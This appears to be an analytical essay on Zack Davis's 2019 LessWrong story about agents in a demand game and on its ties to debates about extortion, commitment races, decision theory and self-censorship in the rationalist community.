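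A 9-bot names 9 unconditionally, so it has no other action to serve as a default, and a ceedeetee who gets 1 from it is better off than if they had never met. Funk-tunul and Cuhzil were both about to name 5, which was her default, and a 9 against Cuhzil's 5 would have left them both with nothing. Yudkowsky's argument about rocks leads to the same distinction, because it treats a threat as something one sets up only because of how the other player is likely to respond. Funk-tunul picks 9 because she expects Cuhzil to name 1, while a 9-bot names 9 whatever the other player is likely to do.

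Someone could still argue that her 9 is a hard bargain, since the rules entitle nobody to 5 and the default is therefore no deal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to extortion encourages more of it, while a successful bargain encourages more trade. By that test even the 9-bots resemble extorters, since each time a ceedeetee names 1, it helps to produce more of them.

### When both sides try to go first

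Announcing a 9 works because only one side does it. If Cuhzil had announced a 9 at the same moment and both had stuck to it, neither would have got anything. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in a 2019 LessWrong post. Agents who see the advantage of committing first will want to do it as early as possible, before they have thought much about what others might do, and these hasty commitments can be disastrous when they conflict.

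*Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that being better at predicting others can be a handicap, because opponents have more reason to make commitments against a player who can verify them. A commenter on Davis's story similarly observed that a human can beat an agent at the demand game if the agent uses updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. If both players can predict each other perfectly, the essay finds no obvious solution. The victim might resolve never to give in, so the extorter foresees this and doesn't try. But it is just as plausible that the extorter resolves to carry out the threat, so the victim foresees this and gives in.

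The proposal to yield only some of the time also addresses this problem, because it removes the reward for committing first. An agent who regards 5 as fair can answer a demand of 6 by naming 4 slightly less than five times in six. The other side then averages just under 5, however early it committed. When two such agents disagree slightly about what is fair, they waste a little of the sum instead of all of it. But the policy deters only opponents willing to adjust to it, and an extorter prepared to nuke rocks as a warning to others could do the same to agents who sometimes refuse.

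## What was the story written to argue?

Davis published the story during an argument about whether LessWrong should avoid politically taboo subjects. He offered it as a picture of people who face the same threat and fail to help one another, and it illustrates this well. He had also just said that calculator makers might do well to defy people who threaten them, but the story supports that advice less than one might expect.

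### Taylor's email

The story grew out of three paragraphs that Jessica Taylor wrote in an email on 15 April 2019. Davis quoted them in a comment under *Funk-tunul’s Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War*. The archived page includes his introduction to them but not the paragraphs themselves, and no other copy has turned up.

In one reply, the reader who worked out that defiance can be advantageous started from Taylor's words and took them to mean that the FDT agents wanted a larger share of the population in the long run. Taylor's version therefore probably already had followers of FDT in a population that changed over time. It may also have given them the goal that most of the plot depends on. The story's subtitle credits Davis with the mathematical adaptation, so the problem with the sums may have arisen in his adaptation.

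Taylor had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation. In the spring of 2019, Taylor and Davis belonged to a small group who thought that political incentives were distorting what leading rationalists said. It is unclear whether the email was about that.

### Calculators that can't display 13

Three days before the story, Davis posted an essay called *Free Speech and Triskaidekaphobic Calculators*. (Triskaidekaphobia is fear of the number 13.) He was replying to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and to the worry that political drama on LessWrong would taint AI safety. Davis compared a community that reasons correctly except on taboo subjects to a calculator that does correct arithmetic but never displays 13. Such a calculator is harder to build than an ordinary one, because its designers have to get arithmetic right and then also handle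 the exception. It is also less useful, because it can't compute 6 + 7 and may fail on (6 + 7) + 1, where 13 is an intermediate result.

One commenter thought the exception was easy to add. One could build a normal calculator, then add a last line that shows a polite error message whenever the answer is 13. People who want cosines would never notice, since no cosine is 13. The commenter warned against inventing a new mathematics in which 13 never comes up. By analogy, LessWrong's members could go on reasoning properly and decline to discuss a taboo question if one arose, which would rarely happen in conversations about AI. If such a question ever became important enough, they could consult widely and then accept the damage on that question alone. The commenter thought the error message would be right even in a society where people burn down the factory of any calculator that displays 13.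 In the commenter's view, one should also try to make that society saner, but not by displaying 13 and dying in the fire.

Davis didn't object to moving political arguments to a different forum. But he took Hubinger to be asking people to have them offline, and he doubted that a discussion nobody can link to matters much. His main objection was that the error wouldn't be confined to the final conclusion, because real questions have many intermediate steps and facts bear on one another. So many subjects have somebody with an interest in distorting them that, in his view, the nonsense spreads through large parts of psychology, history and political science.

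Another commenter strengthened this argument by noting that engineers can leave a gap at 13 because they already understand addition. Someone who was still learning the rules from examples, and believed that 6 + 7 was 15, could easily infer the wrong ones. The commenter thought that people are still learning about human preferences and the nature of politics in this way, and that both could matter for AI.

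The other side answered that many academics who avoid taboo conclusions in public get everything right in private. Davis replied that this helps only the people they talk to in private. A harder objection to meet was that, as far as one commenter could tell, the rationalists' separate forum for politics hadn't saved them from a single major mistake. If silence on a few subjects really corrupts reasoning about many others, years of open discussion should have corrected something.

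Davis's first response to the burning factories was the single word "If." He thought that if the arsonists were obviously bluffing, or only meant to throw toilet paper at the building, manufacturers who cared about arithmetic might do better to announce that they don't negotiate with terrorists. He added that it would be nice if manufacturers with different decision theories or risk tolerances could cooperate. Then he linked to his story, published twelve minutes earlier, as a structurally similar case in which the parties don't cooperate.

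### Who are the 9-bots?

Davis didn't say which characters stood for whom. The arsonists most obviously correspond to the 9-bots, and the manufacturers who leave out the 13 correspond to the ceedeetee, each doing what is sensible for herself. Naming 1 then corresponds to displaying the error message, and defying a 9-bot corresponds to displaying 13 and losing the factory.

The funk-tunul agents are harder to place. Davis's remark about different decision theories suggests that they are the bolder manufacturers, but their founder gives the 9-bots what they demand and makes up for it at the expense of the 9-bots' other victims.

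A complaint Davis had made that August fits Funk-tunul better. He thought people in trouble with an orthodoxy were protecting themselves by denouncing other dissenters. If there are five true heresies, and the authorities burn anyone known to believe more than one, each kind of heretic has to avoid the other four, even though all five have the same enemy. Funk-tunul behaves much like this when she complains to Cuhzil about the 9-bots and then names 9 to her.

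To cooperate, the ceedeetee would have to commit jointly to naming 5 to everyone, but nobody in the story proposes this.

The story is less useful as advice about censors, because Davis's case for defiance was about people who might be bluffing, and a 9-bot never bluffs. If a 9-bot backed down and named 5 in more than one meeting in five, a ceedeetee would earn more by naming 5 than by naming 1. She could work that out with ordinary causal reasoning, so she wouldn't need a special decision theory or a lineage to call a likely bluff.

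Defiance also drives out the 9-bots only because it deprives them of their 9s. But arsonists may lose nothing by burning down a factory, and the fire may frighten other manufacturers into complying.

Even where the analogy holds, the best plan for a small lineage is to submit first and defy later. Applied to the dispute, that plan would mean a few dissenters keeping quiet until there were more of them and then speaking up together. This is closer to the commenter's advice than to Davis's slogan.

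The right time to speak up also depends on how much is lost by staying silent, which is what Davis and the commenter really disagreed about. In the story, the threshold for defiance is a tenth of the population's total earnings, because submission brings a payoff of 1 out of 10. If the bots demanded only 1 and left their victims with 9, the threshold would be nine-tenths of the total, and almost no lineage should ever defy them. The commenter thought that an error message on 13 was a small demand like this. Davis thought that it meant giving up most of arithmetic, and he built that view into the story's payoffs by having the bots demand 9.

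### Who should go first?

The commenter wanted wide consultation before anyone broke a taboo because of the "unilateralist's curse": when many people judge separately whether to take a risky step, whoever goes ahead is likely to be the one who most overestimated its value. Davis accepted this for dangerous technology, where it would be bad if everyone decided alone that their own AI was safe. He suggested that the opposite might be true of ordinary political speech. If everybody would benefit from someone breaking a silence, but the first to speak would suffer for it, then the first to speak are probably those who most underestimated how much they would suffer. Davis wrote that maybe the rest of us should let them.

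This idea proposes mistaken volunteers as the solution to the free-rider problem in the story's arithmetic. A few agents who misjudged how much defiance would hurt them would help the others, but selection would work against them, so a population couldn't rely on them for long. Davis had not worked out the mathematics, and said in a footnote that he had strong psychological reasons to want the idea to be true.

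### Davis's own doubts

Two more footnotes to the same comment undercut the appeal to decision theory. In one, Davis said that he often used the slogan about terrorists, along with timeless decision theory, to justify defying censorship, and that he had very recently realised this was "kind of stupid and/or intellectually dishonest". He said he probably wouldn't change his behaviour if the mathematics came out against him, because it really came from an emotional disposition to tell people who threatened him to do their worst. He suspected that thousands of years of evolution had given him a disposition that fit the decision theory without his having to work it out. In the other footnote, he told readers to be suspicious of the story's assumptions for the same reasons, especially since he had forced the model so that he could finish the post.

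He had used such an argument just that August, after Yudkowsky publicly disavowed some right-wing supporters. Davis thought that Yudkowsky's critics smeared him to extract statements like this, and that timeless decision theory seemed to recommend ignoring them. Taylor didn't see the point. Denying a false accusation tells bystanders the truth and shows them that the accusers are making things up, so it can hurt the accusers more than it rewards them. A ceedeetee who names 1 doesn't expose or hurt a 9-bot like this, so real concessions differ from the story's in this respect too.

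Davis conceded more later, in a discussion under Ozzie Gooen's essay about speaking openly when malicious people are listening. Someone had objected that the slogan makes sense only against an opponent who acts strategically, or one whom a strategist has deliberately made unable to respond. Davis called the objection really important and said he would now drop one of his uses of the slogan. He gave the example of yelling in a canyon and setting off a landslide, where nobody should defend the yelling by saying that silence would have meant giving in to the rocks.

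He still wanted to count evolution, including cultural evolution, as a strategist. This is reasonable, because submitting to 9-bots leads to more of them, so a policy of refusal can reduce their number. Landslides are different, since keeping quiet in canyons doesn't lead to more rocks. The slogan obscures the separate question of whether refusal is worth the losses it causes.

Davis also thought that the landslide would be the speaker's fault, but that harassment by other people in response to the speech would not be. He admitted, though, that a perfectly wise and benevolent superintelligence might tell him to censor himself for the greater good, and said that he would take its advice. On this view, blame is part of how humans settle their quarrels, and an agent that only compares outcomes has no use for it. This is a significant concession, because Davis had been defending his defiance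 with a theory about which choices lead to the best outcomes.

### "Hate life"

The final scene is about blame too. Graddes excuses the 9-bots, who can't act differently, but not her cousin. Tim'liss answers with an altered version of "don't hate the player, hate the game", claiming the 9-bots' excuse for herself. The game is life for these agents, because their payoffs are their children.

The excuse is fairly good while 9-bots are common. A lineage that defied them and also named 5 to the ceedeetee would earn less than the ceedeetee, because the ceedeetee would collect the same 5s plus an extra 1 from every 9-bot. In effect, the funk-tunul agents use what they take from their ceedeetee cousins to make up for what they lose by defying the 9-bots.

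It is much weaker once the war is nearly over. Suppose the 9-bots have gone and the ceedeetee are down to one agent in a hundred. A funk-tunul agent who named 5 to them instead of 9 would lose 4 points in one meeting out of a hundred, or less than 1 percent of her income. Selection would still slightly favour funk-tunul agents who named 9, but she would hardly be forced to do the same.

A reader of *Funk-tunul's Legacy; Or, The Legend of the Extortion War* accused Tim'liss of supporting a race to the bottom in which only reproduction counts, and said that this was not good timeless decision theory. The first charge is fair, although the outcome isn't very bad by the story's own measure, because everyone who is left earns 5 points again if the 9-bots die out. But the ceedeetee disappear, and the same reader noticed that Graddes's plea suggests they care about more than points.

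The second charge is doubtful. Under FDT, an agent cooperates when its own policy affects whether the other agent cooperates. Graddes will name 1 to anyone who is going to name 9, so the theory gives Tim'liss no reason to offer her 5. If something is wrong with Tim'liss, the fault is in her goals.

Few people live under that much pressure. In the calculator discussion, a commenter brought up Zvi Mowshowitz's essays on "super-perfect competition", competition so fierce that nobody in it can care about anything else. The commenter didn't think academics or the leaders of organisations were in that position, but also didn't think they could endorse every taboo idea without consequences. People under less pressure are able to help a cousin, so their failure to cooperate would need a different explanation from the one Tim'liss gives.

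### Reception

The story attracted little attention. An archived LessWrong listing shows it with 13 points from readers' votes and six comments, two of them notes by Davis. The calculator essay had 77 points, and the comment that linked to the story had 42, though presumably for its argument about censorship. The four readers who replied to the story discussed its model and its decision theory. None mentioned censorship, which isn't surprising, because the story never refers to the dispute.

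Davis links to the story in *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, his 2023 memoir of his quarrel with the rationalists. In the part about what he wrote in December 2019, he describes several essays, including one about calculators that he calls "a little post", but he doesn't discuss Funk-tunul.
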